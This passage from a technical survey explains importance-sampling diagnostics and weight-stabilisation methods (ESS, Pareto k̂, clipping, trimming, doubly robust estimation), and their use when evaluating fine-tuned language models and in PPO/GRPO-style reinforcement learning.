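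In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), Dutta, Liu and Tang argue that researchers should stop treating ESS as a general measure of uncertainty. First, the same weights can go with different errors, depending on how much the rewards vary. Second, many methods for evaluating a policy from logs rely partly or wholly on a fitted model of the rewards, so their error may have little to do with how uneven the weights are. They prefer confidence intervals, whose width means the same thing for every method.

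If ESS is very low, the analyst should distrust any estimate that depends on the weights broadly, unless the source was designed for that quantity. A high ESS is much weaker evidence that an estimate is reliable, and clipping the weights raises it without adding information. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version based on KL divergence, which divides n by exp(Σ ŵᵢ log(nŵᵢ)), where ŵᵢ is a weight's share of the total. It suits weights with infinite variance better, but in the middle column of the table it is also 1,000. The KL divergence between any n weights and equal weights is at most log n, so for a sample of 1,000 it cannot exceed 6.9 nats, however far apart the distributions are.

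Chatterjee and Diaconis wanted a diagnostic that was not itself an importance sampling estimate. They proposed the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples of size n, and suggested accepting n when this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. On the coin example, it clearly showed that small samples were inadequate, while the estimated standard deviation was misleading. They proved that an accurate estimate requires a small value. They supported the claim that a small value is enough with a heuristic argument and a proof for certain models from physics, but they also gave a counterexample. In it, the source is uniform over N points and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until n is comparable to N, the sample usually misses that point and every weight is one half.

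The security example is similar. The share from a single sample is 0.001, which clearly passes. The exact average over repeated samples is 0.0101, which just fails, because one run in a hundred has a share of 92%. But an analyst can learn this only by drawing many new samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 500 repetitions in the coin example. Here, 500 repetitions of 1,000 programs would probably include about five insecure programs, so the analyst would already have found the problem directly.

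### The Pareto tail index

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines the upper tail of the weights by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest ones (94 in a sample of 1,000). The fitted shape parameter k̂ describes how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite above k = 0.5.

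Vehtari and colleagues nevertheless set the limit at 0.7 for samples above about 2,000. For smaller samples the limit is 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000. Their method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, which keeps the variance finite but adds some bias. The usual standard error is informative below 0.7, where most of the error comes from variance, but not above it, where bias dominates.

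Solving the rule for sample size gives a rough minimum of 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Halving the error also takes more samples. At k = 0.7, it takes about ten times as many, instead of the usual four.

The k̂ index has an advantage over asking whether the variance is finite in theory, because it describes the weights in the sample. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues used a bell curve in up to 1,024 dimensions as the target and a slightly heavier-tailed distribution as the source. No weight could exceed a fixed bound, so the variance was always finite. But in 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and none of the 10,000 draws had a weight close to it. By 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight, and k̂ rose accordingly. Long responses have the same problem, since the product of bounded token ratios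 is bounded too, but the bound is too high to matter.

k̂ cannot reveal a group of large weights separated from the rest by a gap. Extrapolating from the observed tail works when very large weights are the continuation of moderately large ones, as in the coin example, where seeing 66 heads suggests that 70 is possible. In the security example, no weights fall between 0.9 and 10,000. If the secure programs' weights had some ordinary spread, k̂ would describe that spread and could easily be low. Fitting the tail of w · f instead, which Vehtari and colleagues recommend for some quantities, also fails because every observed value is zero.

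They acknowledge such cases, citing Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, but call it artificial and say they have seen the behaviour in their own work only in very small samples. Their method is best known for its use in leave-one-out cross-validation of statistical models, where the distributions tend to change smoothly. Their experience is less reassuring for fine-tuning that teaches a model to do one specific new thing.

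### The mean weight

The only sign of the problem in the middle column is the mean weight of 0.90. The weights should average one, so the shortfall suggests that about 10% of the target's probability lies where the sample has not reached. If harm is always between zero and one, that part could add anything from 0 to 0.1 to the estimate. Reporting that range is far better than reporting zero. Self-normalising hides the shortfall because it divides by 0.90.

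The shortfall can be hard to see. If the secure programs' weights had a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 1,000 weights would typically vary by about 0.03, so a mean of 0.90 would stand out. With a standard deviation of 5, it would vary by about 0.16, and 0.90 would look normal. If the new model wrote insecure code only 1% of the time, the mean would be 0.99, which is too close to 1 to notice in either case.

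Errors in the ratios can also hide missing coverage. Over 500 tokens, overstating each token's log ratio by 0.0002 nats raises the weights by about 10%, enough to bring a mean of 0.90 back to almost one. A mean far from one therefore proves that there is a problem with the ratios or the coverage, but either problem can still be present when the mean is near one.

### Intervals from the same sample

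Confidence intervals computed only from the observed values are no safer. The normal approximation multiplies the sample's standard error by 1.96, which gives zero for a sample of a thousand zeros. The bootstrap redraws samples from the observed data to see how the estimate varies, but every redraw here would also be a thousand zeros. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that bootstrap intervals are correct given enough data and enough coverage of the target, but warned that practical problems often lack one or the other.

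An interval can be valid without this assumption if the analyst knows the largest possible value of w · f. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error of an average of n values with range b is below b√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the security example b is 10,000, so a 95% interval extends 429 on either side of the estimate, for a harm rate that can't exceed one. An analyst who took b to be 0.9, the largest weight in the sample, would get 0.04 instead, and the interval would exclude the true value of 0.1. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations. These give narrower intervals, but they may miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level implies.

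Dutta and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to test coverage in simulations, where they know the truth and can count how often the interval contains it. The normal interval in the security example contains the truth in 1% of runs instead of 95%. A simulation would reveal this only if its designer had included a behaviour that the old model almost never shows. On real data, the analyst sees only the interval's width, which is zero.

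### Sampling a little from the target

The most effective check uses samples from the new model. Chatterjee and Diaconis thought it pointless to ask practitioners to calculate the KL divergence, because people usually resort to importance sampling when they understand the target poorly. Language models are often an exception. If human judgement is the main expense, an engineer can generate responses from the new model and compute their log weights without having anyone judge them.

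A sample of fifty programs from the new model would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one insecure program. A reviewer could find that program by its log weight of 9.2, without having to recognise the security hole first. A value that high means that the new model writes something the old one almost never wrote. The average of the log weights also estimates KL(p ‖ q) directly, without the ceiling of log n.

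For prompts, the unlabelled new ones serve the same purpose. If a classifier rates some of them as almost certainly new, the old data provide little information about them, even if the weights on the old prompts look uniform. But fifty target samples will usually miss a behaviour that the new model shows once in 10,000 responses.

### Why overlap fails with many features

In the security example a single behaviour separated the distributions, but small differences across many features can also combine to separate them. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in medical and social research that compares treated and untreated people. The usual methods assume strict overlap, which means that for every combination of features the chance of having been treated lies between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above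 zero. For reweighted prompts, the matching quantity is the chance that a prompt with given features is new.

If the two groups are equally large, strict overlap confines every weight to the range from η/(1 − η) to (1 − η)/η. With η = 0.01 that is from 1/99 to 99, which sounds generous. But D'Amour and colleagues show that it also limits the KL divergence to

(1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η) ≈ 4.5 nats

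however many features there are. The KL divergence is the sum of what each feature adds given the ones before it, just as it is for tokens. With 1,000 features, each can therefore add only 0.0045 nats on average.

In the earlier classifier example, each of the 400 features had means that differed by 0.3 standard deviations and added 0.045 nats, so a hundred of them would use up the whole allowance. Strictly speaking, normally distributed features violate the assumption if their means differ at all, because the weights grow without limit in the tails. For other kinds of features, D'Amour and colleagues bound the average difference in means, which can be at most about a tenth of a standard deviation when η = 0.01 and there are 10,000 uncorrelated features.

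A classifier can test the assumption. Under strict overlap, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time, so a held-out accuracy reliably above 99% rules out η = 0.01. Trimming, a common remedy that discards the samples that lack overlap, can then leave very little data. The share of samples with probabilities between η and 1 − η can't exceed (1 − accuracy)/η. If the best possible classifier is 99.9% accurate and the analyst wants probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, at most 1% of the samples remain. The result then applies only to those samples, unless the analyst assumes that the rest behave the same way.

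*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tension that D'Amour and colleagues identified. Adding features usually makes it more plausible that the two groups are comparable once their features are equal, but it also makes group membership easier to predict. With prompts, a richer description makes it more believable that old and new prompts with the same description are equally harmful, but it also helps the classifier tell old from new.

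Using many features doesn't necessarily destroy overlap if they carry little separate information. For instance, the new traffic may differ only in its mix of topics, so that hundreds of features all reflect one underlying change. Similarly, if a new model differs from the old one only in how often it opens with a refusal, and continues identically after each opening, the KL divergence doesn't grow with the number of tokens in the response.

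Assumptions about the outcome can also help. If harm depends only on a short summary of the prompt, the old and new prompts need to overlap only in that summary. D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest removing information from the features, instead of discarding samples, when that information predicts group membership but isn't needed to make the groups comparable. The version number of the app that sent a prompt is a good candidate for removal, as long as people who use the new version don't ask for more dangerous things.

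## Stabilising the weights and what it costs

An analyst who can't collect more data can still make an estimate steadier by changing the weights or how the estimate uses them. Most of these methods reduce the influence of the most heavily weighted samples. This is harmless when those samples resemble the rest, but it makes the estimate badly wrong when the quantity being estimated depends mostly on them.

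For example, an old model might produce 1,000 responses, each rated harmful (f = 1) or harmless (f = 0). Ten have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.505. The weights average one, as they should, but the ten account for half the total weight, and the effective sample size (ESS) is about 40. If the ten are the only harmful responses, the estimated harm rate of the new model is 0.5. If the sample is representative, responses like the ten make up 1% of the old model's output and half of the new model's.

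### Clipping

Clipping at a limit τ replaces each weight w with min(w, τ). With τ = 5, the ESS rises from 40 to about 600, but the plain estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the self-normalised estimate falls to 0.09. The ESS improves because clipping removes the information that half of the new model's responses are harmful.

The bias of the plain clipped estimate is

−Σ q(y) · max(0, w(y) − τ) · f(y)

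which here is −(0.01 × 45 × 1) = −0.45. When f lies between 0 and 1, the bias can never be larger than the average weight removed. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives a similar bound for clipping at both ends, and notes that moderate clipping tends to reduce the total error, especially in small samples.

In this example, clipping does the opposite. It reduces the standard error from 0.157 to 0.016, but the bias is nearly thirty times the new standard error. A 95% interval around the clipped estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.08, far from the true value. Vehtari and colleagues warn that clipping biases the estimated error as well as the estimate.

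Now suppose that half of the ten and half of the 990 are harmful. The true rate is again 0.5, and the self-normalised clipped estimate is right on average, with a standard error of 0.02 instead of 0.08. The plain clipped estimate would be 0.275, because the clipped weights average only 0.55. Analysts who clip should therefore usually self-normalise afterwards.

The limit should grow with the sample size, n. Clipping in this form goes back to Ionides (2008), who proved that the clipped weights have finite variance and that the estimate converges to the true value under weak conditions. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) shows that, for this convergence, the limit need only grow without bound but more slowly than n. A limit of √n, or about 32 for 1,000 samples, meets both conditions.

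They also derive the limit that minimises their upper bound on the error. If the weights have finite variance, it is

τ = √3 · √(n(1 + χ²) / ln(2/δ))

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, this gives about 143 in the example, so it would leave every weight alone. A limit of 5 produces a much better ESS, but this theory gives no reason to choose it.

The better argument for clipping concerns rare, very bad runs. Without clipping, the error that Liang and colleagues can guarantee grows in proportion to 1/√δ, and they construct cases where the actual error grows that fast. With their limit it grows only as √ln(2/δ). Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.5% can therefore take ten times as many samples without clipping, but only about 1.6 times as many with it. (The PPO algorithm in reinforcement learning also clips ratios, but to limit how far a training step moves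 the policy.)

### Discarding, flattening and self-normalising

Discarding sets every weight above τ to zero. The bias is −Σ q(y)w(y)f(y) over the discarded responses. In the example, that sum is the entire quantity being estimated, so the estimate falls to zero, while the ESS rises to 990. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, advise against discarding because in missing-data problems the heaviest samples are the best guide to the cases nobody observed. Evidence that a sample's record is corrupt is a better reason to drop it, whether its weight is large or small.

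Flattening replaces w with w^λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Since q · w^λ = q^(1−λ) · p^λ, the self-normalised result is an average under a distribution between the source and the target. With λ = 0.5, the weight of 50 becomes 7.1 and the weight of 0.505 becomes 0.71. The ESS is about 600 and the estimate is 0.09, nearly the same as with clipping at 5. Flattening preserves the order of the heavy weights, whereas clipping at 5 reduces weights of 6 and 600 to the same value. However, flattening changes every weight, including those that caused no trouble.

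For the self-normalised estimate, if μ is the true target average, then in large samples

bias ≈ −(1/n) Σ q(y) w(y)² (f(y) − μ)

variance ≈ (1/n) Σ q(y) w(y)² (f(y) − μ)²

The table compares the remedies over repeated samples of 1,000. The true harm rate is 0.5 throughout, and every row after the first uses self-normalisation.

| Remedy | ESS | Bias and standard error, harm only in the heavy kind | Bias and standard error, harm unrelated to weight |
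|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain estimate) | 40 | 0, 0.16 | 0, 0.11 |
| Self-normalising only | 40 | −0.01, 0.08 | 0, 0.08 |
| Clipping at 5 | 600 | −0.41, 0.03 | 0, 0.02 |
| Flattening with λ = 0.5 | 600 | −0.41, 0.03 | 0, 0.02 |
| Discarding weights above 5 | 990 | −0.50, 0 | 0, 0.02 |

The ESS, which ignores f, is the same in both cases.

Self-normalising is the safest choice in this table, but it doesn't always help. If all the harm were in the light responses, the plain estimate would have a standard error of 0.0016, compared with 0.08 after self-normalising. The number of heavy responses in the sample would barely affect the plain estimate, but it would still change the denominator of the self-normalised one.

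A self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the observed values. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, describe a simulated sample of 1,000 in which one unit had an estimated inclusion probability below 1/17,000. If that unit had the outcome being measured, an estimate of a proportion without self-normalisation would exceed 17. They say that no unbiased estimate is guaranteed to stay in range for a yes-or-no outcome, and that they would give up unbiasedness to keep the estimate in range.

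The remaining danger is a very small denominator. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) addresses this by setting a minimum for the average weight. The minimum changes the estimate only in the rare samples whose average falls below it, and it leaves the individual weights unchanged. It does not help in the example, where the average weight is already one.

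### How much correction a trained model needs

Training on weighted data makes uneven weights more costly. The training process picks the candidate model with the lowest estimated loss, which may be one whose estimate is too low by chance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, limit this effect in terms of the weights' second moment, 1 + χ². For N candidate models, losses between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than W, no candidate's true target loss exceeds its weighted training loss by more than

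√(2(1 + χ²) ln(N/δ) / n) + 2W ln(N/δ) / (3n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Because n/(1 + χ²) is roughly the ESS, the first term is about what 40 unweighted samples would give in the example. With a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.71 and 0.33. Their sum is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The formula also needs the true second moment, which a sample can badly understate.

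Full correction isn't always worthwhile, because weighting mostly adds noise if the model can already fit the true relation everywhere. Shimodaira (2000) proposed a criterion for choosing λ, similar to the Akaike criterion for choosing between models.

In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) average over several values instead. They fit a linear regression at each of eleven values of λ, from 0 to 1, and combine the fits in proportions that minimise the sum of two terms. One is the squared distance between the combined predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, which is noisy but nearly unbiased. The other is a variance penalty, which favours less weighting. They prove that when the linear model is wrong, the result approaches the best possible mixture of the fits as the data grow. When the linear model is right, a version with a growing penalty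 relies almost entirely on the fits with little or no weighting.

They tested the method on American birth records, training on births from 2016 and predicting birth weights in 2024. The numbers are each method's average squared error, in squared kilograms, minus that of the best method in the same run.

| Labelled births from 2016 | Averaging over λ | No weights | Full weights | Clipped weights |
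|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 | 0.0142 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size tested, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely helped. The differences are small, and the theory covers only linear regression with squared error and bounded weights. The results are a reason to try several values of λ when training a neural network, ideally comparing them on a few labelled target samples, but this is not a tested method for neural networks.

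### Trimming the population

Trimming restricts the question to a set A of inputs where the source and target overlap, and estimates

Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the samples in A

*Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) studied this for comparisons of treated and untreated people. Its rule of thumb is to keep only people whose estimated chance of treatment is between 0.1 and 0.9. For equal numbers of old and new samples, this corresponds to weights between 1/9 and 9.

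In the example, that rule removes the ten heavy responses. The estimate is zero and the ESS is 990, the same as if the analyst had discarded the ten and self-normalised. The difference is that the estimate is now meant to describe only the half of the new model's responses that the old model also gives often. The analyst can correctly report that there was no harm in that half, but it would be false to report that the new model is harmless.

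As an answer to the original question, the trimmed estimate is off by

P(outside A) · (average of f inside A − average of f outside A)

with both averages taken under the target. In the example that is 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. The data inside A reveal nothing about the last term. Unlabelled target samples do reveal the first factor, so an analyst can always say how much of the target the result leaves out.

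Trimming is suitable when the narrower question is useful in its own right. For example, a developer might use old labels for familiar kinds of prompts and pay for new labels on the rest. It helps to define A by features readers recognise, such as language or topic, because few people can judge what "prompts with weights below 9" leaves out.

### Adding an outcome model

A doubly robust estimate uses a model g that predicts f from the input. In the form that Lam and colleagues use for covariate shift, it is

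(average of g over the target samples) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − g(xᵢ))

where the second sum is over the source samples. The first part needs no target labels. The second part corrects the model's errors, and if g is any good, those errors are smaller than the outcomes themselves. Large weights then multiply smaller numbers, which reduces the variance.

Suppose g predicts a harm of 0.4 for the heavy kind of response, whose true harm is 1, and correctly predicts 0 for the rest. The average prediction over many target samples is 0.2. The correction adds 10 × 50 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.3, which brings the estimate to 0.5. The corrected estimate's standard error is about 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the plain estimate.

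If the analyst uses weights ŵ that differ from the true ones, the bias is

Σ q(x) · (ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (m(x) − g(x))

where m(x) is the true average of f at x. The product is zero everywhere if either the weights or the model is exactly right, hence the name. If both are wrong in the same places, the bias can be large. Clipping the weights at 5 makes it 0.01 × (−45) × 0.6 = −0.27, and the estimate is 0.23, hardly better than the model's 0.2. If the analyst instead estimated the heavy weights at 150, the correction would be 0.9 and the estimate 1.1, which is impossible for a harm rate and twice as far from the truth as the model alone. Whenever the weights are more than double their true values where the model errs, the correction overshoots by more than the original error.

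A doubly robust estimate is a good choice when the weights are moderate and the outcome model predicts reasonably well, or when one of the two is almost exact, such as weights computed from accurately recorded model probabilities.

### Two models that are both somewhat wrong

Kang and Schafer tested what happens when neither part is exact. They simulated a survey in which half the people did not respond. The true average outcome was 210, but respondents averaged 200 and nonrespondents 220. Both the outcome and the chance of responding depended on four hidden variables, and the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. The resulting models looked trustworthy. The outcome model explained 81% of the variance among respondents in a typical sample, and each wrong model's fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those of its correct version.

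The table gives the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated surveys.

| Method | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome model alone | 3.26 | 1.72 |
| Wrong weights alone, self-normalised | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 |

Double robustness held when one of the two models was right. When both were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was far worse than the outcome model alone, and more data made it worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone whose estimated chance of responding is almost zero. The error was large even in a typical sample. With 1,000 people, the median error was 5.32, compared with 1.15 for the outcome model.

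Robins and colleagues replied that the example was unusually favourable to the outcome model. When they reversed the roles, so that the analyst saw only the outcomes that had been missing, every doubly robust method they considered beat the outcome model. They blamed the original result on the highly variable weights, a danger Robins had warned about in 2000. They also showed that other doubly robust estimates perform much better. One fits the outcome model with the weights and then averages its predictions. In their rerun of the original simulation with both models wrong and 1,000 people, its root mean squared error was 3.3, against 84 for the standard version and 1.7 for the unweighted outcome model. The standard version's error had been 157 in the original run, which shows how much such figures depend on a few extreme samples.

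Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in another *Comment*, agreed that a simulation in which the outcome model fails is just as easy to build. They suggested a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone where the estimated chance of responding is very small, and a doubly robust estimate elsewhere. This avoids enormous weights, but it relies entirely on the outcome model where there are the fewest data to check it.

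In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer denied that they were recommending the outcome model for general use. It had done well in their example because its positive and negative errors among the non-respondents happened to cancel. They also showed another use for the weights. In a variant of the simulation created by a third commentator, Zhiqiang Tan, the outcome model fitted respondents almost perfectly but was badly wrong for people unlikely to respond. Plotting its errors against the estimated chance of responding clearly showed the problem, and adding a flexible function of that chance to the model fixed it. With 1,000 people, the root mean squared error fell to 1.27, as low as that of any of Tan's doubly robust estimates.

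This is a sensible check for reweighted model outputs too. If the outcome model's errors grow with the weight, the model needs to be fixed before anyone relies on it. But with only ten heavy samples, the plot may be too sparse to show anything. When weights are highly variable, Robins and colleagues recommend either trying several versions of both models and reporting how the answer changes, or giving no estimate for the whole population.

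### Reporting a stabilised estimate

Anyone who clips weights should report the ESS before and after, the share of the total weight removed, and the estimate at several clipping limits, including no limit. For the original example, where all the harm is in the ten heavy responses, the report would look like this.

| Limit | ESS | Weight removed | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
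| None | 40 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 64 | 18% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 287 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 602 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 924 | 48% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The answer depends on the limit. If harm were unrelated to weight, the last column would stay near 0.5 and clipping would be easy to defend. Because harm is between 0 and 1 and the weights average one, adding the share removed to the plain estimate gives an upper bound on the unclipped estimate. At a limit of 5, the unclipped estimate is therefore between 0.05 and 0.50.

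The analyst should choose the main limit before seeing the harm ratings, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one that gives the result they want. The equivalent for flattening is to report the estimate at several values of λ. For trimming, it is to report the share of the target left out and describe what was in it.

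## Correcting stale or mismatched samples in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model on responses the model wrote. Training is on-policy if the model that wrote the responses (the source) is identical to the model being trained (the target), in which case every importance weight is one. In practice the two nearly always differ a little, so the training code multiplies each token's contribution to the update by an importance weight. Researchers disagree about whether the weight helps by correcting the difference or by keeping the model from changing too fast.

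### Why the samples are off-policy

Sampling is slow, so engineers collect a large batch of responses and update the model several times before sampling again. Only the first update in each batch uses samples from the current model. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two updates per batch on one task and four on another.

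Asynchronous systems add a delay, because the sampler keeps generating responses with old weights while the trainer updates the model. The resulting difference is called policy lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this lag into updates made while the sampler is generating a response and updates made while the finished response waits in a pool.

The third cause remains even when the sampler and trainer have identical weights. They usually run in different programs, which can compute different probabilities for the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this gap turns on-policy training into off-policy training. The gap is wider in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning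 Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies these routing differences as the main source of mismatch in these models.

Let q be the probability the sampler gave a token, p the trainer's current probability, and pₛ the probability the trainer would calculate using the sampler's weights. Then

p/q = (p/pₛ) · (pₛ/q)

The first factor comes from the policy lag and the second from the numerical discrepancy between the programs. If q = 0.21, pₛ = 0.20 and p = 0.24, the factors are 1.2 and 0.95, and the full ratio is 1.14. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the ratio in modern systems mixes both effects. To separate them, the trainer has to process the responses once more with the sampler's weights.

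### The ratio and the clip in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, gives each token an advantage A, an estimate of how much better than expected things went after that token. It maximises the sum over tokens of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where r is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under an older one, and ε is often 0.2. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps this formula but calculates the advantage more cheaply. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, every token in a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one has −0.58.

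The reward may come from a reward model or from a program that checks answers, as in the mathematical tasks used to test most of these methods. The importance ratio can correct for differences between the policy that wrote a response and the policy being trained, but not for a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

In PPO, each token contributes r · A · (gradient of its log-probability) to the update, where r is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. The clip sets this contribution to zero when A is positive and r exceeds 1.2, or when A is negative and r is below 0.8. In both cases the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. The clip does not affect a token with positive advantage and a ratio of 0.5. PPO drops clipped tokens from the update, whereas ordinary weight clipping keeps a heavy sample at a reduced weight.

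So r appears twice in PPO, as a weight that corrects the sampling and as the quantity that decides when to stop.

### One token, a prefix or the whole response

The token ratio is an incomplete correction. Suppose an old model starts 90% of its solutions with algebra and 10% with a diagram, and the new model starts half with each. After the first token, both models assign the same probabilities to the next 99 tokens. Four methods give these later tokens the following weights.

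| Method | After algebra | After a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio (PPO, GRPO) | 1 | 1 |
| Length-normalised ratio (GSPO) | 0.994 | 1.016 |
| Full-sequence ratio | 0.56 | 5 |
| Cumulative token ratio | 0.56 | 5 |

The token ratio corrects the choice of each token but not the chance of reaching that point in the text. Diagram solutions therefore supply 10% of the training data for later tokens instead of 50%. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of all the token ratios, (r₁r₂…r_T)^(1/T). This weight is numerically stable, but it gives a biased correction and here has almost the same effect as no weight.

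The full-sequence ratio is the ordinary importance weight of a response, but its variance can be high even when few tokens are clipped. Suppose the token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the ratios average one. Only about one token in 8,000 has a ratio outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. But over 1,000 tokens the variance of the log weight is 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5, and the ESS is e^(−2.5), or 8% of the number of responses. An engineer who sees almost no clipping could easily mistake these samples for nearly on-policy ones.

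In the same example, a response whose log weight is two standard deviations above average has a correct weight of 6.8, and one two standard deviations below average has a correct weight of 0.012. GSPO gives them 1.002 and 0.996. A clip at 0.2 would almost never affect ratios this close to 1, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) proposes the cumulative token ratio, which multiplies the token ratios only up to the current token. The ratios for later tokens average one regardless of the earlier tokens, so including them adds variance without correcting anything about the current token. The reduction in variance is large early in a response and disappears at the end.

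| Position in a 1,000-token response | ESS, token ratio | ESS, cumulative ratio | ESS, full-sequence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 78% | 8% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 8% | 8% |

The proof that the cumulative ratio is unbiased requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far. The implemented method instead uses the GRPO advantage, which depends on the outcome of the whole response. The method is therefore still biased, because the old policy wrote everything after the text so far.

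Two models were trained to solve competition mathematics using Python code. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.2% on four benchmarks when trained with GRPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 51.4% with the cumulative ratio. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6%, 55.5% and 58.8%, respectively.

Most of the gain on the larger model came from widening the clip range for later tokens. With a fixed range, the model scored 55.7%, only 0.2 points more than with GSPO. The cumulative ratio spreads out as the response gets longer, so a fixed range clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones. Zhang, Ye and colleagues therefore widen the range in proportion to the square root of the token's position, from about 0.78–1.65 at token 100 to 0.45–4.9 at token 1,000.

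### Capping or masking the mismatch between programs

Other methods target the numerical discrepancy. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the GRPO term for a token as k · min(r·A, clip(r)·A), where k = pₛ/q and r = p/pₛ. The clip then applies only to r, the policy's own movement, so k needs a separate limit. The training library verl uses a similar arrangement with three policies: the one that generated the response, the one from which the clip measures movement, and the current one.

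Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces each token's ratio k with min(k, C) for a fixed cap C. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilises training even when the sampler uses heavily rounded weights. IcePop keeps k if it lies between two limits and otherwise drops the token. Sequence-level methods apply a cap or mask to the product of the ratios over the whole response. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked on these methods in *When Speed Kills Stability*, and verl has since added a version that rejects responses by the geometric mean of their ratios.

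Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap treats equal disagreements unequally. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of d, then

k = pₛ + (1 − pₛ)·d

With d = 5, the ratio is 4.6 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.04 for one with a probability of 0.99. Capping the ratio at 2 therefore affects only the first token. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) instead caps d, at 3.3 by default, which lowers the two ratios to 3.07 and 1.02.

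In a trained mixture-of-experts model, they found a mean squared ratio that implies an ESS of only about 4%, even for single-token weights. They then compared the methods by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics. The numbers are average percentage accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
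| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Capped full-sequence ratio | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS comes first each time, but its lead over IcePop is less than a point, and results for the same method often vary by half a point or more between runs. The other methods rank in a different order from model to model.

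A poorly chosen cap did far more harm than using no correction. When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 on the first model, accuracy fell to 8.9%. That cap affected 4.3% of tokens, about as many as CIS did, but mostly tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain. The share of clipped tokens is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

### When the sampler falls behind

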